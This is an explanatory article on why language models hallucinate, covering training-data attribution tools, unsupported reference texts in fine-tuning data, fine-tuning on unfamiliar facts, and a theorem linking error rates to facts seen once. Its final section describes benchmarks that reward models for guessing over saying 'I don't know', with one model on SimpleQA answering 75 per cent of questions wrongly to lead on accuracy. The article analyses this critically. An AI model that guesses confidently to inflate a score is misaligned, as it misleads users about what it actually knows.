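Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of a model's output. Some matches are irrelevant. When a reporter asked about Microsoft's 50th anniversary for The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*, one match led to a document involving the Soviet Union. Even a relevant match may not have mattered, because the model might have produced the same words without it. Ai2 found the sum 36 + 59 and its answer, 95, several times in its training data. Anthropic had studied the same sum in its own model and traced the answer to internal calculations, as GeekWire reports. These are different models, so neither finding refutes the other. Together they show that a model can give an answer found in its training data without copying it.

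The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first, except for very short pieces. A falsehood that a model has reworded would be hard to trace for the same reason. HKUST Library's suggestion that text without a match may be a hallucination would be a poor guide to noisy data, because a true sentence in new wording would have no match and "vegetative electron microscopy" would match its source exactly.

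### Estimating which documents mattered

Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate what the result would be. A common formula is

$$\text{influence}(d, q) \approx \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(d)$$

where $d$ is a training document, $q$ is the question with the model's answer, and $L$ is the loss on each. The gradient $\nabla L(d)$ records how the loss on the document changes as each parameter changes, and so which adjustments training on it would make. $\nabla L(q)$ records the same for the answer. If the two point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. $H^{-1}$ corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some changes in the parameters than to others.

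Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built a version called TrackStar and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole pretraining corpus. The storage it needs is much greater than for word searches:

| Tool | What it looks for | Text covered | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | exact words | 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 TB |
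| Infini-gram mini | exact words | 46 TB of text | 20 TB |
| OLMoTrace | exact words from a model's answer | 4.6 trillion tokens | 40 TB |
| TrackStar | estimated influence | 160 billion tokens | 87 TB |

TrackStar uses about 540 bytes per token, compared with Infini-gram's 7.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with an ordinary keyword search on 5,415 facts. The keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, placing at least one in its top ten results for 84.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But the passages TrackStar chose had more effect on the model. One more training step on such a passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages from the keyword search. The passages that most increase a model's chance of giving a fact are therefore often not the ones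 that state it.

The same holds for false answers. For 28.5 per cent of the 1,592 questions the model got wrong, TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer, and many of these answers were correct in another sense. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as a name, which suggests the model was often guessing from fragments. When asked which language "Présent" is in, it answered English, and one of the top passages was a website notice repeating "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". Few of these errors resemble the microscopy phrase, which a model could copy whole.

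Influence estimates can also fail badly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts so that they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. A widely used method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in only one, but under 10 per cent when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions brought that share close to zero. The nonsense phrase would be hard to trace because it occurs in many documents and closely resembles a real term that occurs in far more.

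Part of the problem is that the standard gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Yu and colleagues show that it contains a factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token. If the model is 99 per cent sure of a token, that token counts for a hundredth of what it would without the factor. Averaging over a long document then dilutes the effect of the few tokens that matter. Removing the factor and scoring only each document's most influential tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The improvement is large, but the test used invented facts in a small fine-tuning set. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

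### How the error gets back into the data

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. Correcting the 1959 scan would not remove the phrase, because it also appears in other papers online and in older snapshots of the web.

AI-written text can add new copies of the phrase to training data. A researcher might ask a model for help with a methods section and get the phrase in the reply. If a journal published the paper, a web crawler could then collect it for the next corpus. Each step is plausible, but nobody has traced this phrase through all of them. AI researcher François Chollet told Freethink that he expects such problems to grow as more model-written text enters training data.

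The loop may also make the error harder to filter out. A quality filter might discard the misread page because the half-sentences around the phrase make no sense together. But such filters are meant to keep fluent, formal prose, including a published abstract that contains the phrase.

A keyword filter could remove this one phrase, but someone has to notice an error before anyone can filter for it. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week for signs of fraud, listed "vegetative electron microscopy" only after the chemist had spotted it. A keyword filter would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. If the filter missed a few copies of the phrase, perhaps because of a hyphen or a line break, a model would be trained on the phrase without the explanation.

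## Noisy data: training answers that their inputs do not support

A training answer can be true and still cause hallucination if the input paired with it does not support it. This happens mostly in fine-tuning, where a model learns from pairs such as articles and summaries, tables and descriptions, or questions and answers. Ji and colleagues call this fault source-reference divergence, where the source is the input and the reference is the example answer.

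Such pairs encourage a model to invent details because the training loss counts every token of the example answer equally, whether or not the input supports it. Suppose an article about an election does not give the year, but its summary mentions "the 2016 election". A model that never adds a year gives "2016" almost no probability, so its loss on that token is high. It can lower the loss by giving more probability to the year most common in similar training examples. Over many such pairs, the model learns to add a detail of the expected kind, even when it cannot determine the right one from the article.

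### Summaries with details the article lacks

XSum is a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the journalist's introduction to the article and often contains facts that the rest of the article does not. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators compare 500 articles with the journalists' summaries and with those of four models trained on XSum. In 76.9 per cent of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. The models' rates were similar, from 73.1 to 79.3 per cent.

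The journalists' additions were presumably true, though the annotators did not check them. Even for the best model, over 90 per cent of the hallucinations were wrong. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The journalist's summary added the year, 2016, which was correct. One model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. (Models trained on XSum also invent people's nationalities, which the section on biased data covers.)

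The training pairs do not account for all of this. Only 7.4 per cent of the journalists' summaries misrepresented something in the article, compared with 16.9 to 19.9 per cent of the models'. Pretraining also made a difference. Of the summaries from the one pretrained model, 34.7 per cent were faithful to the article or at least true, compared with 25.3 to 27.3 per cent for the other three models, which were trained on the same pairs.

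A more direct test varies the share of bad pairs in the training data. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) divides XSum's training set into about 150,000 pairs whose summaries name something absent from the article and 50,000 clean ones. With the amount of training data held fixed, models trained on noisier mixtures produced fewer correct names and other details, but their ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the reference summary, rose. A model that guesses at the journalist's extra details will sometimes match them. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) describes the same problem in generating text from tables, where scores based only on the reference penalise an output for leaving out unsupported information. A developer who relied on such scores could choose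 the less truthful model.

Clean references reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built *ToTTo*, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions, by having annotators take real Wikipedia sentences and delete whatever the table did not support. The annotators deleted, for example, a statement that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a German under-23 title. This step changed 85.3 per cent of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. Parikh and colleagues then assessed two models, and only 76.2 per cent of the more faithful one's outputs were fully supported, compared with 93.6 per cent of the human-edited sentences. In one output, Western Province won a 1939 rugby match 17–6, but it had actually lost by that score.

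### Whether to blame the dataset or the model

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, studied three collections of conversations in which people could draw on a passage of text when replying. Two linguists examined 200 human replies from each collection, then 200 replies from each of three models fine-tuned on that collection. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported by the passage.

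| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Dziri and colleagues counted anything that the passage could not confirm, so the human figures do not mean that people made false statements in two thirds of their replies. Opinions and personal experiences made up more than half of the unsupported content in every collection. Such remarks are normal in conversation, but they become a problem when a developer uses the conversations to train a system that is supposed to stick to its sources.

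Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models amplify the fault, except for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. The evidence is strong for GPT-2, whose rates were 15 to 19 percentage points above the human ones. It is weaker for the others, because with 200 replies in each group, a gap of less than about nine points could be due to chance. Only one of DoHA's three gaps is larger than that, and CTRL's increases are about one point or less. The human rate is also uncertain. Less expert annotators who checked 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia put it at 74.4 per cent, which would leave GPT-2 only about seven points higher.

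Dziri and colleagues suggest that the amplification may occur because unsupported replies are easier to learn. "I love that band" suits almost any passage about music, while a supported reply has to fit a particular passage. They also suspect that the way models choose words when generating text contributes, but they did not test these explanations separately.

CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained with extra labels that steer it towards objective, supported replies, shows how much the training method matters. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it hallucinated far less than the people whose replies it learned from. However, 42 per cent of its replies were supported but did not fit the conversation, and many copied large parts of the passage. Dziri and colleagues blame both the datasets and the models, and these results suggest the same, but the researchers could not measure how much each contributes without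 a model trained on clean conversations. *FaithDial* (2022) provides clean conversations by rewriting the hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. People rated models trained on the new version as more cooperative and engaging, and the benefits carried over to the other two collections.

### Translations unrelated to the source

Machine translation offers the clearest evidence that mismatched training pairs can make a model's output irrelevant. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) describes a model that turned a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections into fluent but unrelated English, which began "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and continued in the same style.

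To find out what causes such output, they trained one small model on 160,000 correct pairs of German and English sentences. They trained four more on the same pairs plus 21,000 mismatched ones, which made up about 12 per cent of the enlarged training set. The pattern of mismatch was different for each of the four. All five models then translated the same 21 German sentences, including one that means "this is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future".

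| Mismatched pairs added | Translation of the example sentence | Failures in 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | correct | none |
| 21,000 different German sentences, each with a different English one | "the us, in particular, is not alone." | 7 unrelated |
| 21 English sentences, each paired with 1,000 different German ones | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." | 9 unrelated, 8 of them copied from the training data |
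| 21 German sentences, each paired with 1,000 different English ones | began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" | 16 repetitive |
| 21 mismatched pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | "that is what she said." | all 21 gave the wrong English learned in training |

The type of failure depended on the pattern of the mismatch. A model that had seen one German sentence with a thousand different translations tended to produce repetitive phrases, while a model that had seen a thousand different German sentences with the same English translation tended to output that translation for new German text too. The 21 test sentences were in the training data for the last two rows but not for the two rows above them, so the models in those upper rows had extended the fault to sentences they had never seen.

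Ordinary testing would have missed these failures. On the standard test set, each model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, stayed within 0.4 points of the clean model's. One likely reason is that the mismatched sentences came from a different collection than the correct ones, so the faults affected text unlike that in the test set. Raunak and colleagues found the same patterns in English-to-German translation, but with fewer failures. The models had only 42 million parameters, so the exact counts may not apply to larger systems.

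The fault can spread when developers use one model's translations to train another. Raunak and colleagues had their models translate the original 160,000 German sentences again. An automatic check flagged 41 likely hallucinations in the original pairs and 120 in the clean model's translations. It flagged 688 in the translations from the model trained on English sentences that were each paired with many German ones. These counts are probably too low, because the check missed many of the repetitive outputs.

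### True answers the model did not know

Fine-tuning can also cause hallucination even when every training answer is correct and is exactly what the question asks for. If the model did not learn the fact in pretraining, it may learn to give answers for which it has no basis. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model.

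The researchers first established which facts the model knew. They asked it each question 170 times, with varying sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, as happened with 36 per cent of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size drawn from different classes of fact, and tested it on questions not in the training set.

| Facts used in fine-tuning | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Questions it reliably answered before, after 50 passes |
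|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After thorough training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before (last column), even though none of the training answers was false.

The damage comes late. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts in a mixed set but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones beforehand made almost no difference. Accuracy fell as the model went on to learn them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results from mixed sets:

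$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The formula accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The effect was weaker but still present for question types that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

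Later work on other models confirms the effect. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93 per cent and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed high when they left out the unknown facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies to control exactly what the model knew. When every training example of one type, such as people's universities, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. This drop came after only three passes through the training data, so stopping early may not always be enough. A few new facts did much less harm if the training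 set also included familiar facts of the same type.

The usual explanation is that the model learns to guess, but Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. To test this, they taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes, such as Loc_fcfb42. Both kinds were equally unfamiliar, so if guessing were the cause, they should have lowered accuracy equally. But a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and a million codes by at most 4. With 10,000 places of each kind, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

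Their mathematical account treats the model's memory as a store of links between places and countries. Learning that place $j$ is in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an older place $h$ by

$$\delta = \eta \,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \,\langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

The vectors $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the model's representations of the two places, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are those of the two countries, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answers the model currently expects, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The final factor measures how similar the places are. Bergadena resembles Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. A random code has little in common with Milan, so training on it barely changes that answer.

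This is good evidence that guessing is not the only cause, but it doesn't rule guessing out. The experiment with invented places used a single type of question, and similar names do not obviously explain why Gekhman and colleagues also saw errors on types of question absent from training. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model had known before, but a model that had learned to guess would show it most clearly on questions it had never been able to answer.

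### Removing or rewriting bad answers

The simplest remedy for unsupported references is to delete them, but how well this works depends on the dataset. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024), removing sentences that named something absent from the source lowered the hallucination rate by 26.8 per cent on CNN news summaries. On XSum, the best result was a 3.3 per cent reduction, achieved by dropping whole examples. XSum's summaries are one sentence long and most contain unsupported details, so dropping those that do leaves little to train on.

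Developers can also trace a model's errors back to its training data. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) starts with 20 summaries in which a model had invented a person, and estimates which training examples influenced them. Removing those examples reduced hallucinations on New York Times articles by 30 to 70 per cent.

Rewriting references keeps examples that filtering would remove. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) reports that filtering harms performance on small or very noisy datasets. On hospital records, models trained on rewritten references were more faithful than those trained on original or filtered ones.

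Correcting a small number of training examples can reduce hallucination. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two medical students checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. They found 286 statements that the accompanying hospital notes did not support, though the doctors may have known many of these from elsewhere. Llama 2 70B averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after fine-tuning on the original 100 summaries, and 1.55 after fine-tuning on corrected versions. One summary from the model trained on the originals included an instruction to raise a diabetes drug to a dose that appeared nowhere in the notes. The checking took each student about 36 hours.

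GPT-4 needed the corrections less. It averaged 0.70 hallucinations per summary with five of the original summaries as examples in its prompt, 0.40 with five corrected ones, and 0.45 with no examples. Each average comes from only 20 summaries, so the differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that a strong model needed examples at all.

### Limiting the harm from unfamiliar facts

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, removing unknown facts from the fine-tuning set prevented most of the late decline. They report that Llama 3's developers took a similar approach, matching fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. But developers shouldn't keep only the facts a model knows best, because the model in the experiment did better overall after training on facts it had answered correctly only some of the time.

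Sometimes fine-tuning is meant to teach new facts. Dang and colleagues found that adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training substantially reduced the errors. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model on familiar facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on new facts as well, with a penalty whenever its predictions moved away from the copy's. The loss of old knowledge shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, the method reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

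Another option is to keep the unfamiliar questions but change their answers to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the questions were unfamiliar, the model answered 58.7 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Without the change, it answered every question and got 43.0 per cent right. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell from 57 to about 22 per cent, but the share answered correctly also fell, from 43 to about 36 per cent, because the model had learned to decline some questions that it could have answered.

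The "I don't know" labels need to match the facts that the model being trained has learned. Developers often train small models on a larger model's answers, which can include facts the small model lacks. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on trivia questions, using "I don't know" as the training answer wherever the model supplying the labels had answered wrongly. When a 13-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, the small model gave on average 125 per cent more wrong answers than when the labels came from its own attempts.

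Part of that increase comes from the small model answering more often, because the larger model's labels contained fewer examples of "I don't know". The small model also gave 11 per cent more correct answers. Over the five training lengths tested, it gave about 7,900 more answers, split almost equally between right and wrong. The experiment cannot show whether the extra errors came from the unfamiliar facts or from the smaller number of "I don't know" examples.

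## Facts that appear only once: the birthday problem

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out one person's date from other people's, whereas spelling has rules that a model can learn from some words and apply to others. A model can therefore give a birthday reliably only if it memorised the date from its training text. Some people's birthdays appear there only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all.

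### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

The birthdays in a corpus can be used to estimate how often a missing one would come up, even though nobody can count the missing ones. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. It approximates the missing mass, the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain.

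Suppose someone reads 1,001 statements of people's birthdays in random order. The last statement is new to the reader only if it is a one-off, meaning that it appears nowhere else in the set. Because the order is random, the last statement is as likely to be a one-off as any other. If 200 of the 1,001 statements are one-offs, the chance that the last one is new is therefore about 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues cite a guarantee that, for a sample of a million statements, this kind of estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true value with 99 per cent probability.

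They call the corresponding figure for a training corpus the singleton rate:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training statements, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of facts that appear in exactly one of them. "I don't know" does not count as a fact. The singleton rate is the number of these facts divided by the number of statements, not the number of people. If eight of ten statements give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different person's birthday, the rate is 0.2, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once.

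The method assumes that each statement is an independent draw, but web pages copy from one another. If ten sites copy a birthday from one obituary, the birthday no longer counts as a singleton, even though it has only one source. Such copying would make a raw corpus look more complete than it is.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer whenever it hadn't seen the birthday. Pretraining works against this because it pushes a model towards calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, and similarly for every other percentage. Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker condition, which compares the model with its training text at a single threshold. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates, the threshold is a probability of 1/364, just above that of a blind guess. If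 $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers to which the model gives more than that, its miscalibration is

$$\delta = \left|\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})\right|$$

where $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})$ is the share of the model's own answers that fall in the set and $p(\mathcal{A})$ is the share of answers in the training distribution that do.

Suppose 70 per cent of the model's answers fall in $\mathcal{A}$ but only 60 per cent of the training answers do. The model is overconfident, and it pays for this in its loss. Multiply the probability of every answer in $\mathcal{A}$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to one. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is then

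$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A}) = 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$$

A positive slope means that making $s$ a little smaller lowers the loss. Training can keep improving the model this way until the slope and $\delta$ are both zero. The argument assumes only that the model is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the argument. The base model was well calibrated, and the version after reinforcement learning (later training that rewards preferred answers) was less so.

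A model can be calibrated even if it has learned very little. If someone's birthday was not in its training data, it can give each of the 365 dates the same probability and be perfectly calibrated. But when it writes an answer it has to give one date, which will be wrong 364 times in 365.

### From judging answers to writing them

To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with judging one. Their imaginary test consists half of valid answers, drawn from the training distribution, and half of wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can take it by accepting the answers in $\mathcal{A}$ and rejecting the rest. If every question has the same number of valid and wrong answers, the result is

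$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question. So the model's error rate in writing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them.

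The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Half of the test items for a question are wrong dates, split equally among the 364 possible ones, so each wrong date makes up 1/728 of the items. The model accepts a wrong date only if it would write that date with a probability above 1/364, which is twice that share.

If valid answers that the model rejects make up 15 per cent of the test, they make up 30 per cent of the training distribution. A calibrated model must then also put about 30 per cent of its own probability on answers below the threshold. Valid answers can take up very little of that, because each gets at most 1/364, so nearly all of it goes to wrong answers.

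A judge can expect to do no better than a coin toss on a birthday that the corpus never gives. Nothing in training depended on the date, so it might as well have been chosen at random after training finished. A judge that rejects every date is correct about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which counts for half the test, and accepting some dates does not improve its expected score. Doubling that half gives an error rate equal to the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

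### The theorem, with numbers

Their Theorem 2 covers any method of training on $N$ statements, and holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

- err is the share of answers that are wrong, when questions come up as often as they do in the training distribution.
- sr is the singleton rate.
- $W$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays if one ignores leap years. The 2 above it counts the valid responses, namely the right date and "I don't know".
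- $(6\ln N + 35)/\sqrt{N}$ allows for an unrepresentative sample, and shrinks as $N$ grows.
- $\delta$ is the miscalibration.

The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. With 100 million statements, $\ln N$ is 18.4 and $\sqrt{N}$ is 10,000, so the third term is 0.0146. If the singleton rate is 0.2, subtracting both terms leaves 0.18. A perfectly calibrated model has a $\delta$ of zero, so it would get at least 18 per cent of its answers wrong.

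Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to this floor. It memorises every birthday in its training text. For everyone else, it answers "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training distribution, and otherwise picks a random date. The last column of the table gives an upper limit on its errors, which again holds with 99 per cent probability.

| Training statements | Third term | Floor for a calibrated model | Most that the memorising model gets wrong |
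|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bounds on error in the upper rows are small because the proof is loose for small corpora. They do not mean that a small corpus is safer. For large corpora the two columns are nearly equal, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can have.

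The memorising model gets every singleton right and makes errors only on birthdays absent from its training data. Singletons indicate how often those missing birthdays will come up, so the theorem does not imply that models get singletons wrong. Whether a real model retains a fact it has seen once has to be tested by experiment, and experiments have measured how accuracy varies with the number of documents that mention a fact.

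The floor also depends on the assumption that users ask about people, such as Einstein, in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, more of the answers will be wrong.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof assumes a corpus without false statements, so a real corpus should produce more errors than the floor. It also assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of many other facts. For example, a model that has never read what someone's native language is can often infer it from where they grew up. For yes-or-no questions the theorem gives no floor, because there is only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 2. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate result.

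A model can avoid the error floor mainly by having a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator and having it answer "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is badly calibrated as a model of text, so its lack of errors is consistent with the theorem. Occasional abstention is not enough, because the proof already covers models that decline to answer as often as their training text does. People rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday. To get below the floor, a model has to decline more often than the text it learned from, and pretraining discourages that.

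Several researchers and journalists have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues hold that it is inevitable only for base models. In OpenAI's summary of their work, they explain that models can abstain when uncertain. They also say that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions cannot be answered. The two claims are compatible, since a model that declines an unanswerable question loses accuracy but does not hallucinate.

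### Testing the link

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theorem, which did not include questions or "I don't know" as an answer. They used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film facts, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 of its own. A hallucination was a combination that didn't exist, such as *Dune: Part Two* with Christopher Nolan as its director. When they varied how often facts repeated, raising the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

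The theorem subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate, so it does not predict 100 per cent at the top of that range. For the bound to hold there, miscalibration must have been about half or more. Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect, because the exact relation between hallucination, miscalibration and the singleton rate varied with the model and the data.

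They then fine-tuned four larger models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models trained on data with lower singleton rates again hallucinated less, and they also learned faster. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond bigrams, but it doesn't isolate the role of singletons. The number of training examples was fixed, so more repetition also meant fewer different people to learn about.

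Miao and Kearns also made models deliberately miscalibrated, which the theorem suggests should allow fewer errors. Late in the training of the smaller T5 model, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40 per cent, but accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly flat, when ordinary training would have kept improving it. The model probably became overconfident about the repeated facts and so was less likely to generate facts it had barely learned. It may also state the repeated facts unprompted. For reasons nobody has explained, late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition reduced their hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent.

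### Can a model escape by giving up calibration?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework depends on a simpler property than calibration. They call it innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A model with no innovation cannot hallucinate, since the framework assumes that all its training data is true, but a model with some innovation hallucinates with high probability, even if it is badly calibrated.

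The argument assumes that true statements are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones, and that nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true. If both assumptions hold, a model that generates a statement that is not in its training data is choosing almost blindly from mostly false statements.

More data doesn't solve the problem either. Under these two assumptions alone, Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination fell as the corpus grew and eventually disappeared, so it remained possible that a large enough corpus would end hallucination. They could rule this out only by adding a third assumption, about the probabilities of unseen statements. Das and Srivastava rule it out without that assumption, for any model that keeps producing new statements.

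This extends the theory to more models, but it still covers only the same kinds of fact. Real models often generate new statements that are true because they follow from something in the training data, such as an arithmetic result that no document contains. The theory excludes these cases because it assumes that unseen statements are indistinguishable. It also cannot represent a refusal to answer, so it does not rule out refusal as a way to avoid hallucination, an option that Kalai and colleagues emphasise.

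Another branch of theory studies a program that sees ever more examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of valid strings, and must produce new ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that for any countable collection of possible languages, some program eventually stops making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers larger collections and allows the program to keep making errors forever, up to a set rate. For some collections, a program can succeed only if the allowed rate is high enough, and for others no program can succeed at any rate. So even with unlimited examples, whether a program can avoid errors depends on how varied the possible languages are. The setting is too abstract to predict an error rate for birthdays.

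### Why later training does not stop the guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a model to decline questions about unknown birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this, since most give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a random guess at a birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point, while declining scores nothing. Under such grading, declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

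Accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates, as with two models that Kalai and colleagues compare on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined only about 1 per cent. The other got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined about half. The guessing model is two points ahead on accuracy, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 and the cautious model −4.

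Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state in their instructions how sure a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

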